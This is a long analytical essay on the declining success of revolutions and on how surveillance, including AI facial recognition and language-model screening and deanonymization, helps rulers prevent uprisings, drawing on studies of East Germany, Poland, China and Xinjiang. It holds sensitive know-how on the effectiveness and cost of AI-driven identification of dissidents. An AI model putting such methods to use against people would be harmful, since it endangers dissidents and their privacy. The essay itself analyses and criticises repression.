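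Beissinger attributes the increase to where people rebel. Rebels near a ruler's offices can disrupt his government most, but his police and soldiers can easily reach them. Rebels in the mountains are safer, but life in the capital can go on almost normally despite the rebellion. Beissinger calls this trade-off the proximity dilemma. The Chinese Communists and the Taliban each needed about two decades to get from the countryside to the capital. Armed rebels in cities won only about one time in five, which supports Engels's advice to stop relying on barricades.

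The growth of cities also let rebels gather in numbers that a government would hesitate to attack. Beissinger illustrates this with Kyiv. In October 1905 a crowd of 20,000 gathered on the main square and demanded that the tsar resign. Mounted Cossacks charged them, and an armed rising soon afterwards lasted four days before troops crushed it. In 2004 about 200,000 people gathered on the same square to protest against a stolen election, and within days there were almost a million. The government considered a crackdown but decided against it.

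The world had 13 cities with more than a million people in 1900 and 578 in 2023. Before 1985, 70% of urban revolutions were armed, but since then 73% have been unarmed. Urban revolutions that get closer to the ruler's office are more likely to succeed, so governments try to keep crowds away from it. Russian officials set aside protest sites far from the centre of Moscow, and Myanmar's generals built a new capital hundreds of kilometres from Yangon, the country's largest city.

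Beissinger's and Chenoweth's findings conflict less than they appear to. Beissinger's two successes a year is a count, while Chenoweth's 34% is a share of attempts, and a count can hold steady or rise while the share falls. If half of 60 campaigns succeed in one decade and a third of 96 succeed in the next, successes rise from 30 to 32. Beissinger also compares recent decades with the early twentieth century, when most urban revolutions were armed and failed, whereas Chenoweth compares the 2010s with the 1990s. Beissinger's data end in 2014, too early to include most of the decline, and he told both interviewers that revolutions had recently become less successful.

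Successful revolutions have increased fourfold, but there are also roughly four times as many independent states as there were in 1900, so the chance of a successful revolution against any one ruler may have barely changed. The comparison is rough because Beissinger also counts revolts against colonial rule.

### Why a smaller share succeed

Some of the decline could come from people attempting more uprisings in places where they were always likely to fail. Suppose 60 campaigns produce 30 successes in one decade. In the next decade, 60 similar campaigns produce another 30, but people inspired by them start 36 more against much stronger governments, and only 2 of those succeed. The success rate falls from 50% to 33%, even though no movement's chances have got worse. The weakest autocracies may also have fallen in the 1990s and 2000s, leaving the stronger ones.

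Chenoweth is sceptical that movements now face tougher regimes, because observers tend to judge how strong a regime was after they know whether it fell. Bashir's government, for example, looked immovable until it fell in 2019. The criticism is fair when applied to guesses about particular countries, but researchers could avoid the problem by using only facts that were known before each uprising, such as how long the ruler had been in power and how he paid his army.

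Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. At its peak, the average unarmed campaign involved 2% of the population in the 1980s, 2.7% in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. Organisers can now fill a square through social media without first building an organisation that could plan a general strike or negotiate with a government. More than half of the campaigns in 2010–19 had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades, and this violence gave governments an excuse for harsher repression.

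Holmberg tested some of this by comparing campaigns from 1945–99 with those from 2000–13. He found that the later campaigns mobilised fewer people and were worse at exploiting their opponents' dependence on others, such as police and workers who might refuse to cooperate. His data could not show whether marches had replaced strikes or whether social media had weakened organisation, and they cover only the first four years of the 2010s.

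Even if we measured a fall in participation accurately, we would not know its cause. People may stay at home because organisers are worse at their job, or because the police have arrested the good organisers and everyone else is afraid. Average participation would also fall if the count included many more small movements. The violent fringes are equally hard to interpret. Beissinger thinks crowds have become more riotous partly because governments have become more violent towards them.

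In the interview with Nicholasen, Chenoweth emphasized digital repression more and gave an example from Sudan in 2011. Someone in the security services allegedly created a Facebook page for a fake uprising, and about 17,000 people said they would attend. The police arrested some of those who came and tortured some of them for their passwords, which led to more arrests. Even so, protesters brought down the same government eight years later.

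The timing also suggests that digital repression did not start the decline. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (2022), found that success rates had been falling since 2001. Beissinger thinks digital technology was a serious problem for rulers until about 2015, when they began to benefit from it more than their opponents did. If both are right, surveillance could have worsened the decline only in its later years.

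Rulers have also had many successful uprisings to study. They have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, and sometimes they wait. After hundreds of thousands protested against a rigged election in Belarus in 2020, Alexander Lukashenko held on, with Russian support, until the crowds shrank and the police could arrest those who were left. His police stayed loyal throughout, and strikes at state factories faded within weeks. *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (Maksimovic and Raqib, 2026) argues that authoritarian governments have modernised their repression while movements have come to rely on street protest, which is visible but may put little pressure on anyone.

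Rulers have plausibly learned how to defeat unarmed uprisings, but the effect of this learning is hard to separate from the effect of the growing help they get from one another. Russia and China have given friendly governments weapons, money and surveillance technology. Beissinger thinks this help and weaker American support for opposition movements have made revolution harder. Chenoweth doubts that American pressure ever mattered that much.

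Armed campaigns also succeed less often than they used to, which protesters' reliance on Facebook and marches cannot explain. Stronger or better-supported governments could explain both declines, though the decline in armed campaigns' success began in the 1970s and may have its own causes, such as the end of Cold War sponsorship. Nobody has yet separated these explanations convincingly, and Chenoweth, who is writing a book about the decline, still calls it puzzling.

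Chenoweth recorded 60 new unarmed campaigns in 2000–09 and 96 in 2010–19, the most in any decade since 1900. Unless many more people were trying to start campaigns, this rise is evidence against the claim that surveillance has made governments good at stopping movements before they can gather large crowds.

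## How surveillance stops a revolt before it starts, and where it fails

A ruler who waits until a hundred thousand people are marching has to hope that his soldiers will obey him. Arresting the few organisers a week earlier is much safer. Researchers call this preventive repression, meaning action against opponents before they can organise, and it requires the ruler to know whom to arrest.

### Why a few early arrests might be enough

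*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows why a few people can matter so much. Joining a riot gets safer as it grows, because the police cannot arrest everyone. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must join before he will. Someone who badly wants change and has little to lose has a low threshold.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

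Now suppose the police arrest the person with threshold 1 that morning. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but the next most willing person needs to see two rioters and sees only one. The riot stops at one person, although the other 98 are as angry as before. Arresting the person with threshold 60 instead would have stopped the riot at 60 people, so the police gain more by finding early movers. Fear could work even better than arrests, because nobody would start if cameras raised everyone's threshold by one.

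The economist Kuran (1989) used a similar idea to explain why revolutions surprise people. When open opposition is rare, people who hate a government pretend to support it, so nobody can tell how close the country is to revolt. The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 surprised the CIA, the KGB and even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution.

Arrests are usually less powerful than the example of the square suggests, because it has only one person at each threshold. If the square held 1,000 people, with ten at each threshold from 0 to 99, the police would have to catch all ten people with threshold 0 to prevent a riot. If they caught only nine, the tenth would start rioting, the ten people with threshold 1 would join, and the riot would spread to everyone left.

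People also don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members sometimes joined too early or held back too long, with an average error rate of about 3%. In groups of 1,000, where the average person would join once a quarter of the others had, everyone soon joined. Without the errors, average participation was 26%. In large groups, some people joined early by chance and prompted others to follow, while the outcome in groups of ten remained hard to predict. Arresting early movers should therefore work better against a small conspiracy than against a large, angry population.

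### Why cheaper detection means more repression

Technology can help organisers as well as the police. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model what happens when it helps both. Their model has two players, a government and an opposition group, who choose at the same time. The government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression, and the opposition chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organising. *S*(*r*) is the chance that the government stops the group from organising at all. If it fails to, *G*(*p*) is the chance that the opposition brings it down. The government therefore falls with probability

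[1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*).

Each player values winning at 1 and losing at 0, minus the burden of its own effort. Better technology, *t*, makes both kinds of effort less burdensome.

The government increases repression until the drawbacks of any more would outweigh the reduction in risk. It represses more when technology makes detection easier, and also because it expects better technology to help the opposition. Repression therefore rises with technology in every version of the model, even one in which the technology helps only the opposition. The effect on the opposition could go either way, because organising gets easier but the effort is also more likely to be wasted.

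Dragu and Lupu work through a simple case in which *S*(*r*) = *r*, *G*(*p*) = *p*, and the two efforts cost *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*. The government's best choice is then *r* = *tp*, and the opposition's is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving the two equations together gives these results:

| Technology (*t*) | Chance of stopping the opposition early | Chance that an organised opposition wins | Chance that the government falls |
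|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

In the model, better technology at first makes the government more likely to fall. The risk peaks at about *t* = 0.58 and then declines, because so few groups survive long enough to organise. This could explain why people first saw the internet as a threat to dictators and later as helping them. But *t* has no real-world unit, so we can't use the model to determine which side of the peak any country is on.

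A ruler who can choose among technologies does better. In the model, he would always block a tool that helped only organisers and welcome one that helped only the police. With only tools that help the police, the chance that he falls from power goes down at every step.

Dragu and Lupu also point out that a decline in violence against protesters might be bad news, because it could mean that governments are preventing protests from forming. They predict that, other things being equal, organised opposition movements will become rarer as technology improves. The record number of new unarmed campaigns in the 2010s fits this prediction poorly but does not refute it, because other things may have changed too.

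The model also leaves out the possibilities that repression makes people angrier and that the government represses the wrong people, both of which matter a great deal here.

### What AI adds

Before the police can arrest an organiser, they have to collect information, link records about the same person, read or listen to what people say, and decide whom to investigate first. AI has changed some of these tasks much more than others.

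Governments could already collect a great deal of data without AI. China has about 400 million surveillance cameras, according to the political scientist Rory Truex (*Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*), and phones and payment apps record where people go. AI helps mainly by identifying people by their faces. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes research on Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro. Police have used it to identify people who attended earlier protests and arrest them before the next one.

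Linking records is harder when people use false names online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from descriptions based on their posts. The agents searched the web and correctly identified 67% of the users, for $1 to $4 each. About one in ten of the names they gave was wrong.

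These people were easier to find than most dissidents would be, because all of them had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles before the researchers removed the links for the test. In a much harder test, software had to match accounts from different film discussions on Reddit. It found only 2.8% of the matches when the researchers required 99% of its answers to be right. Careful dissidents still have some protection, though people who have been careless for ten years probably have much less.

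The biggest change is in how much of the collected data can be read. The journalist James Ball, who reported on Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency, recalls that the agency collected far more than it could analyse (Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*). When it had to justify the programme to Congress, the only success it could show was that the system had helped to catch one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab.

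Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read text very cheaply. Older software usually searched for keywords or needed many labelled examples of each new topic. A language model can work from a short description of what to look for, and can summarise or translate conversations. It can do the same with phone calls once software has transcribed them.

People working for governments have already tried to use these models. In February 2025, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to China whose users had debugged code with it for a tool to find human rights protests on social media. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that the users also wrote sales material that described sending the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests abroad.

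Software can also score people by how suspicious they seem, so that police know whom to investigate first. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) describes leaked documents about surveillance systems that China exports. The software flags users or internet traffic with unusual patterns, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity.

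All this reduces a ruler's need for informers and censors, who may be lazy or have sympathies of their own. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that governments used to struggle to recruit, train and monitor enough people for this work. Her colleague Jennifer Pan was more cautious, because China had mass surveillance before language models, and the same models now produce huge amounts of new text that somebody has to sort through. Nobody knows yet whether surveillance and censorship now cost less overall.

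Law also doubts that AI has made control much cheaper. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. That estimate includes public security in general and predates current AI models, so it is weak evidence of how much money they save.

### A hundred innocent suspects for every organiser

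Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults are organising a revolt. Software catches 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 organisers and 99,990 other people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 101,000 people flagged are organisers.

Real software would probably do much worse, because political organising is rare and organisers try to look ordinary. Its accuracy would also be hard to measure, because if the police arrest someone before he acts, they may never learn whether he would have.

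Software of this kind usually gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which it flags a person to the police. A lower cut-off might catch 99.9% of the organisers but flag 5% of everyone else, adding 400,000 innocent people to the list to find nine more organisers. A higher one might flag only 0.1% of innocent people but catch only 80% of the organisers, missing 200 of them.

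Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, use the term "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" for the problem of choosing the cut-off above which the government treats someone as a threat. If the government sets it too low, it punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if it sets it too high, real opponents escape. They argue that better engineering cannot remove the dilemma, because threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the figures.

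Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, which they call "threshold whiplash". In China, local officials get better evaluations if they prevent protests and petitions, so they crack down too hard, especially at sensitive times. When this causes trouble, Beijing loosens the rules and uses propaganda to repair the damage, then later tightens control again. Since March 2022, large internet platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the national internet regulator and update them when the systems change. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as evidence of constant debate within the government about how much error to accept, though a government that only wanted to oversee powerful companies would require the same filings.

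### The blank-paper protests

Their main example is the end of China's "zero-COVID" policy. For nearly three years officials had used lockdowns, mass testing and health codes on people's phones to stop outbreaks. A red code could bar someone from trains and public buildings. In June 2022 officials in the city of Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 people who had lost access to their bank savings, many of whom were planning to protest. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials.

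On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, in western China, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had stopped residents from escaping. Over the next few days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on dozens of university campuses. People held up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship without saying anything a censor could object to. Some in Shanghai also called for Xi Jinping, China's leader, to resign.

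The police had some of the world's most extensive surveillance, but it did not stop these crowds from forming. The protests had few organisers to arrest in advance. Millions of people had the same complaint and heard about the same fire on the same day, so many of them probably became readier to join a protest at the same time. Afterwards the police used phone location records to trace people who had been there, and filled the gathering places with officers. The protests soon stopped. On 7 December the government dropped most of its COVID restrictions.

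This is good evidence that a state can watch almost everyone and still miss a protest, but weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma. Officials locked down whole districts to stop a virus, and most of the people they confined were never suspected of disloyalty. The government had also begun to relax its rules on 11 November, before the fire, and the virus was spreading faster than officials could test people, so the government might well have dropped them that winter anyway.

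### When a ruler can live with the errors

Better information can reduce both errors at the same time, so the dilemma could become too small to matter, even though Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that no cut-off removes both. Suppose the police run a second, equally accurate test on the 101,000 suspects, using different information. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the new list has about 980 organisers and 1,000 innocent people. About half the people on the list are now organisers, and the tests have missed only about 20.

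In practice, different tests would wrongly flag some of the same people. An organiser's sister may call him every day, visit his flat and know all his friends, so she would look suspicious in her phone records, her location history and her contacts. More data would not necessarily clear her. A second test helps most when it measures something quite different from the first.

The damage from a mistake also depends on what the police do with the list. Arresting 101,000 people would fill the prisons and anger their families. Running a language model over their online accounts would cost about $100,000 to $400,000, at the $1 to $4 a profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, and the innocent suspects might never know. A ruler can therefore watch many people while arresting few, which avoids much of the backlash that the dilemma depends on.

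Officials may not want fewer mistakes. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials accept wrongly targeting many people to avoid missing one real threat. She thinks the public turned against the COVID controls in 2022 because lockdowns had disrupted daily life for much of the population. If mistakes affect only a small minority, and everyone else thinks cameras reduce street crime, there may be no backlash. Roberts added that greater accuracy could strengthen surveillance by giving people less to be angry about.

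Suspects are also much more likely to be guilty when a ruler looks for plotters among his own officers and officials. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 most senior are planning a coup. The original test, which catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, would find nearly all 20 and wrongly flag about 20 others. About half the suspects would be guilty after a single test, because plotters are a hundred times more common in this group than organisers were among the public. A coup also needs only a few people, so arresting two of them may be enough to stop it. Surveillance may therefore protect rulers better against coups than against popular uprisings, and coups have ended far more autocracies. The main difficulty is that some of the people a ruler needs to watch probably run the surveillance.

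### What frightened people do not say

Repression also makes it harder for a ruler to find out what people think. In 1988, after 15 years in power, the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet held a referendum on extending his rule. He was confident he would win, but he lost. Dragu and Lupu explain that he had few ways to tell whether people supported him or were afraid to say they didn't.

Some rulers try to find out what people think without letting the public find out too. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) gives the examples of petition systems and opinion polls that only officials can read. China also lets people complain online about some policies, which shows the government where the trouble is, but removes posts that might help people act together.

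Officials have their own reasons to hide bad news. A local party secretary whose promotion depends on having few protests may stop petitioners from reaching Beijing, or leave incidents out of his reports. Software trained on those reports will underestimate unrest in his district.

AI has a related weakness that the political scientists Eddie Yang and Molly Roberts call the authoritarian data problem. Software learns to recognise dissent from examples of it, and frightened people produce few examples. Yang tested this in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using Chinese censorship data and an AI experiment. The software became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, and the problem was worst during political crises, when a ruler most needs accurate censorship. Adding more data did not easily solve the problem.

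People who do speak often use puns, nicknames and words that sound like forbidden ones. Human censors still have to judge many of these cases, according to Law. Protesters who held up blank paper left no words to detect. But such a trick works best the first time, because censors who have seen one picture of a blank sheet can set the software to look for others.

Censorship also affects what AI systems learn about politics in general. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with software trained on the Chinese version of Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two associated very different adjectives with ideas such as democracy and collective action. Foreign models can pick up some of the same slant. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers asked four American models about 37 countries, and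 that the models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in those countries' main languages than in English. If a ruler asked such a model what his people thought, its answer might repeat some of his own propaganda.

The data problem is probably smaller for the police than for the public. Platforms can keep the posts they delete and give them to the police as training data, and the police can use models without the restrictions that apply to public chatbots. Yang found that data from freer countries improved AI's ability to censor, although Law notes that it cannot fully replace local examples because the slang is different. Language models have already been trained on enormous amounts of uncensored text, so they may need fewer local examples than older software did, but none of these methods can recover the posts that people were too afraid to write.

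### How far private data gets round the problem

Private data could reveal some of what people will not say in public. A man who praises the president at work may complain about him to his wife, search for news from abroad, or turn off his phone before visiting a friend.

This works best if he doesn't know he is being watched, which creates another trade-off for the ruler. Secret surveillance gives honest information but doesn't frighten anyone, and if the ruler makes it visible to frighten people, they become careful in private too. Dragu and Lupu note that governments do both, hiding some of their digital surveillance while openly stationing soldiers in the streets. If a government uses private messages as evidence in many trials, people will soon learn not to write them.

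Even perfect knowledge of people's opinions would not show who was about to revolt. If 6 million of 10 million adults dislike the government, a list of their names doesn't show which of them will act. The ruler needs to know each person's threshold, meaning how many others would have to protest before that person joined, and most people have never had a reason to work out their own. Many of those who held up sheets of paper in Shanghai in November 2022 may have had no plan to protest a week earlier, so their messages would not have revealed one.

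## What surveillance has done for rulers so far

Surveillance can miss an outburst like the one in Shanghai and still help a ruler in ordinary years. To find out how much it helps, researchers have compared places the police watched closely with similar places they watched less. The best of these studies are on East Germany, Poland and China.

### Informers in East Germany

In the 1980s East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together more than 1% of the population. The informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. The Stasi usually avoided trials. Its officers preferred to block someone's promotion, keep a student out of university, or ruin a reputation with a partly true rumour.

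Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how Stasi surveillance affected people after the East German regime had gone. The Stasi recruited more informers where it expected opposition or wanted to protect important factories, so comparing all places with many and few informers would be misleading. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Leaders in Berlin made nearly all political decisions, but each of the 15 districts had its own Stasi office, which decided for itself how to watch people. These neighbouring counties could therefore have much the same economy and politics but quite different numbers of informers.

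In the average county, 0.38% of people were informers who actively spied. Where the share was 0.14 percentage points higher, people later earned 84 euros a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They also trusted strangers slightly less and took less interest in politics.

These effects appeared after 1990, so they don't show that informers made East Germany itself poorer. The method is also valid only if nothing else important changed at a district border, which is plausible because districts could not make laws. But an energetic Stasi chief may have worked alongside equally strict party officials, and the figures would then include some of the officials' influence.

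The Stasi did not prevent the opening of the Berlin Wall in November 1989. Distrust should have helped the government, since people who suspect each other find it hard to organise, and the Stasi also knew who many of its opponents were. In June that year it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 activists. On 31 August, ten weeks before the Wall opened, the minister, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether they were about to face another rising like that of 1953, and a colonel assured him that preventing one was their job.

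Knowing 2,500 names was of little use against the crowds in Leipzig, since most of the marchers belonged to no group. Surveillance also could not stop tens of thousands of people from leaving through Hungary, or make the Soviet army intervene. It may have helped the regime last as long as it did, since East Germany had no mass uprising between 1953 and 1989, but the Wall and the hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers in the country also helped.

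### Secret police and strikes in Poland

Surveillance can also make people angry enough to protest. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) tested this in Upper Silesia, an industrial region of communist Poland. They compared declassified lists of secret police officers in 297 towns and villages with the locations of 276 strikes linked to Solidarity, the independent trade union that led the opposition in the 1980s.

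Hager and Krakowski found that places with more officers had more strikes. Each additional officer was associated with an increase of 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical place is from the average). When they compared each place with itself over time, the increase was 0.16. They also found less sabotage in places with more officers, measuring it by how little people produced on the "voluntary" Saturdays that the state made them work.

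They suggest that people protested out of anger, but also to prove they were not informers. One dissident who was rumoured to be an informer responded with a public hunger strike. They also argue that opposition groups discouraged sabotage to avoid giving the government an excuse for violence. Solidarity cannot explain the fall in sabotage, though, because the sabotage figures end in 1979, a year before workers founded it.

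The police may have sent more officers to places where they expected strikes, which could also explain the link between officers and strikes. To deal with this, Hager and Krakowski looked at Catholic priests whom the police had persuaded or blackmailed into spying early in the regime. These priests helped recruit other informers. The Church decided where priests served, so whether a town got one whom the police could compromise was partly luck.

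At first this test seemed to confirm that surveillance caused protests. But in 2024 Hager and Krakowski published a correction because they had left their control variables out of one stage of the calculation. With the variables included, the estimated increase in protests per officer fell from 0.15 standard deviations to 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The correction didn't overturn the sabotage result. Hager and Krakowski point out that the corrected test uses few observations, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect on protests.

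The remaining evidence that surveillance provoked Poles to protest is therefore mostly correlational. The evidence that it failed to stop them from organising is stronger, since about a quarter of all Poles belonged to Solidarity in 1981.

### Facial recognition after unrest

Cameras and databases may cause less resentment than informers, because no friend or neighbour has to betray anyone. The political scientist Xu Xu compared the two kinds of surveillance in China using an experiment, a national survey and a study of the 2015 Tianjin port explosion. Both discouraged people from taking part in politics, according to a summary in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). Xu argues that digital surveillance can spread quickly because people barely notice it and so do little to resist it.

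In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied what Chinese police bought and what happened afterwards. They matched nearly 3 million government contracts with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software, and with news reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They compared prefectures, the level of local government between a province and a county.

After unrest, the police bought more facial recognition software and more cameras. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest raised software purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next three months. These purchases had barely increased before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. This is some of the best evidence that surveillance technology reduces a ruler's need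 for police, although hiring fewer officers in one year doesn't necessarily make the force smaller.

It was harder to find out whether the software worked, because the police bought it where people were already protesting. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. Local weather affects whether people in a prefecture also protest when there are protests elsewhere in China. They tested whether weather that usually favoured unrest had a weaker effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

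An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and facial recognition combined with more cameras reduced it by about half. Extra cameras alone made no clear difference. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought for their own purposes made no clear difference either, which suggests that the result wasn't just due to better-run local governments.

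The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so a police force that bought this software may also have cracked down in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked for some of these, including police hiring, and the result held up. Only about a quarter of the events they counted were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as to boycott. They say in a footnote that they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

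The purchases also helped the companies. In the two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that the contracts gave companies access to police data. One city's contract, for example, was for a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

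Economists have often argued that dictatorship discourages innovation because inventors fear that the state will take what they create. In this industry, spending on repression seems to have funded innovation instead, which would give a ruler better tools for future repression. But Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of these inventions were small, and a count of software releases is weak evidence of how useful each one was.

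### Arrests instead of benefits

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that better surveillance will probably lead rulers to treat their people worse. A ruler who can't tell his determined opponents from people who are only mildly unhappy may spend money on clinics and schools for everyone. This doesn't win over the determined opponents, but it keeps the others from joining them. Once he can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper than paying for services for everyone.

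Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that China built in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a train ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, and some 280 others finished later.

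Xu estimates that counties in the prefectures that finished early went on to spend 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the method. This is weak evidence of repression, because the extra money may have gone toward running the new system. His spending figures also end in 2007, only two years after these prefectures finished.

The second stage added street cameras, which the government tried out in 660 counties and city districts between 2008 and 2012. Xu found that these places then each had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. Prisoner numbers in the last and largest group of places to get cameras had followed almost the same trend as elsewhere until the cameras arrived, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the increase.

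The gap had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most of the active dissidents by then, or that the rest had learned to hide. The other counties may also have caught up by installing their own cameras.

Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties that got the first stage early. Places with the new street cameras also had fewer hospital beds than expected. This fits Xu's theory, but a county with a limited budget might cut back on clinics just to pay for the cameras. We would need counties that got the cameras free to separate the two explanations.

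Xu's study is better evidence about what officials do with information than about how well it protects them. At least in China, they seem to have used it to arrest more people, with no sign that it made them more generous.

### How many people Xinjiang needed

Xinjiang, in north-western China, has probably had the most intensive surveillance in the world. About 26 million people live there, nearly 12 million of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. After deadly riots in 2009 and several attacks by Uyghur militants, the region's new Communist Party leader, Chen Quanguo, began a huge security campaign in 2016. Police collected DNA and iris scans from much of the population, set up checkpoints with facial recognition, and made people install monitoring software on their phones.

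The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined these records and flagged people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch examined its phone app in 2019 and found that using too much electricity or avoiding the front door could make someone a suspect. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and arrested another 706, about two-thirds of those flagged in total. The calibration dilemma does little to constrain a government willing to lock up that many of its suspects.

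Researchers commonly estimate that the camps held a million people or more. The Chinese government called the camps vocational training centres and said in 2019 that everyone in them had graduated. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity.

All this took a lot of people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in Chen's first year, roughly one for every 250 residents. The Stasi, built up over decades, had one full-time employee for every 200 East Germans. Many of the jobs in Xinjiang were for low-paid police assistants, and many of the recruits were themselves Uyghurs. More than a million officials also regularly visited families, most of them Uyghur, sometimes staying for days and asking about their religious habits. The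 region's security spending nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan.

Outside Xinjiang, China also relies on people to watch its citizens. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how the government has combined digital technology with grassroots organisations.

The Chinese government says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since 2017. Mass detention might have achieved that without cameras, so no one can say how much the technology contributed. Xinjiang is also poor evidence that surveillance lets a few people control many, because Uyghurs are less than 1% of China's population and Beijing could pay for the campaign with money from the rest of the country. A ruler who tried to control his whole population this way would have no larger country to draw on.

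### Who buys surveillance

Surveillance technology has spread far beyond dictatorships. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, the political scientist Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. About 51% of advanced democracies had it, compared with 37% of closed autocracies, which hold no real elections. Richer countries can afford more of it, and the survey included systems such as motorway cameras even if nobody used them against the opposition.

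Chinese companies were the largest suppliers in Feldstein's survey. They sold to 63 of the countries, while American companies sold to 32. Beraja and colleagues later found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, and that they bought more in years of unrest. Russian companies have sold phone interception systems to several former Soviet states. In 2025, leaked documents showed that the Chinese company Geedge Networks had supplied internet monitoring and censorship equipment to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

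Democracies export this technology too. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that can read everything on a phone. Xu notes that Chinese political prisoners have sued the American company Cisco, whose networking equipment the Golden Shield used. So cutting off Chinese exports might raise the price of surveillance, but it would not stop a determined ruler from buying it.

In October 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, a survey of how governments misuse five technologies: facial recognition, spyware, social media monitoring, mass interception of communications, and tools that copy the contents of phones. It concludes that governments of all kinds use them to control people and frighten critics. Its examples of facial recognition come from Brazil, Britain, Israel and the Palestinian territories. Its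 spyware cases involve Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Sudan, but also Poland, Greece and the American immigration service, among others. Because Privacy International chose these cases to illustrate abuse, they do not show how common such abuse is or whether it works.

In a democracy, voters may still be able to remove a government that spies on its opponents. Poland's Law and Justice government used Pegasus spyware against opposition politicians, including the manager of the opposition's 2019 election campaign. The party won that election but lost power after the next one, in 2023. The greater danger is that spying helps a government weaken the courts, newspapers and rival parties that make it possible to vote a government out.

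### Whether surveillance keeps regimes in power

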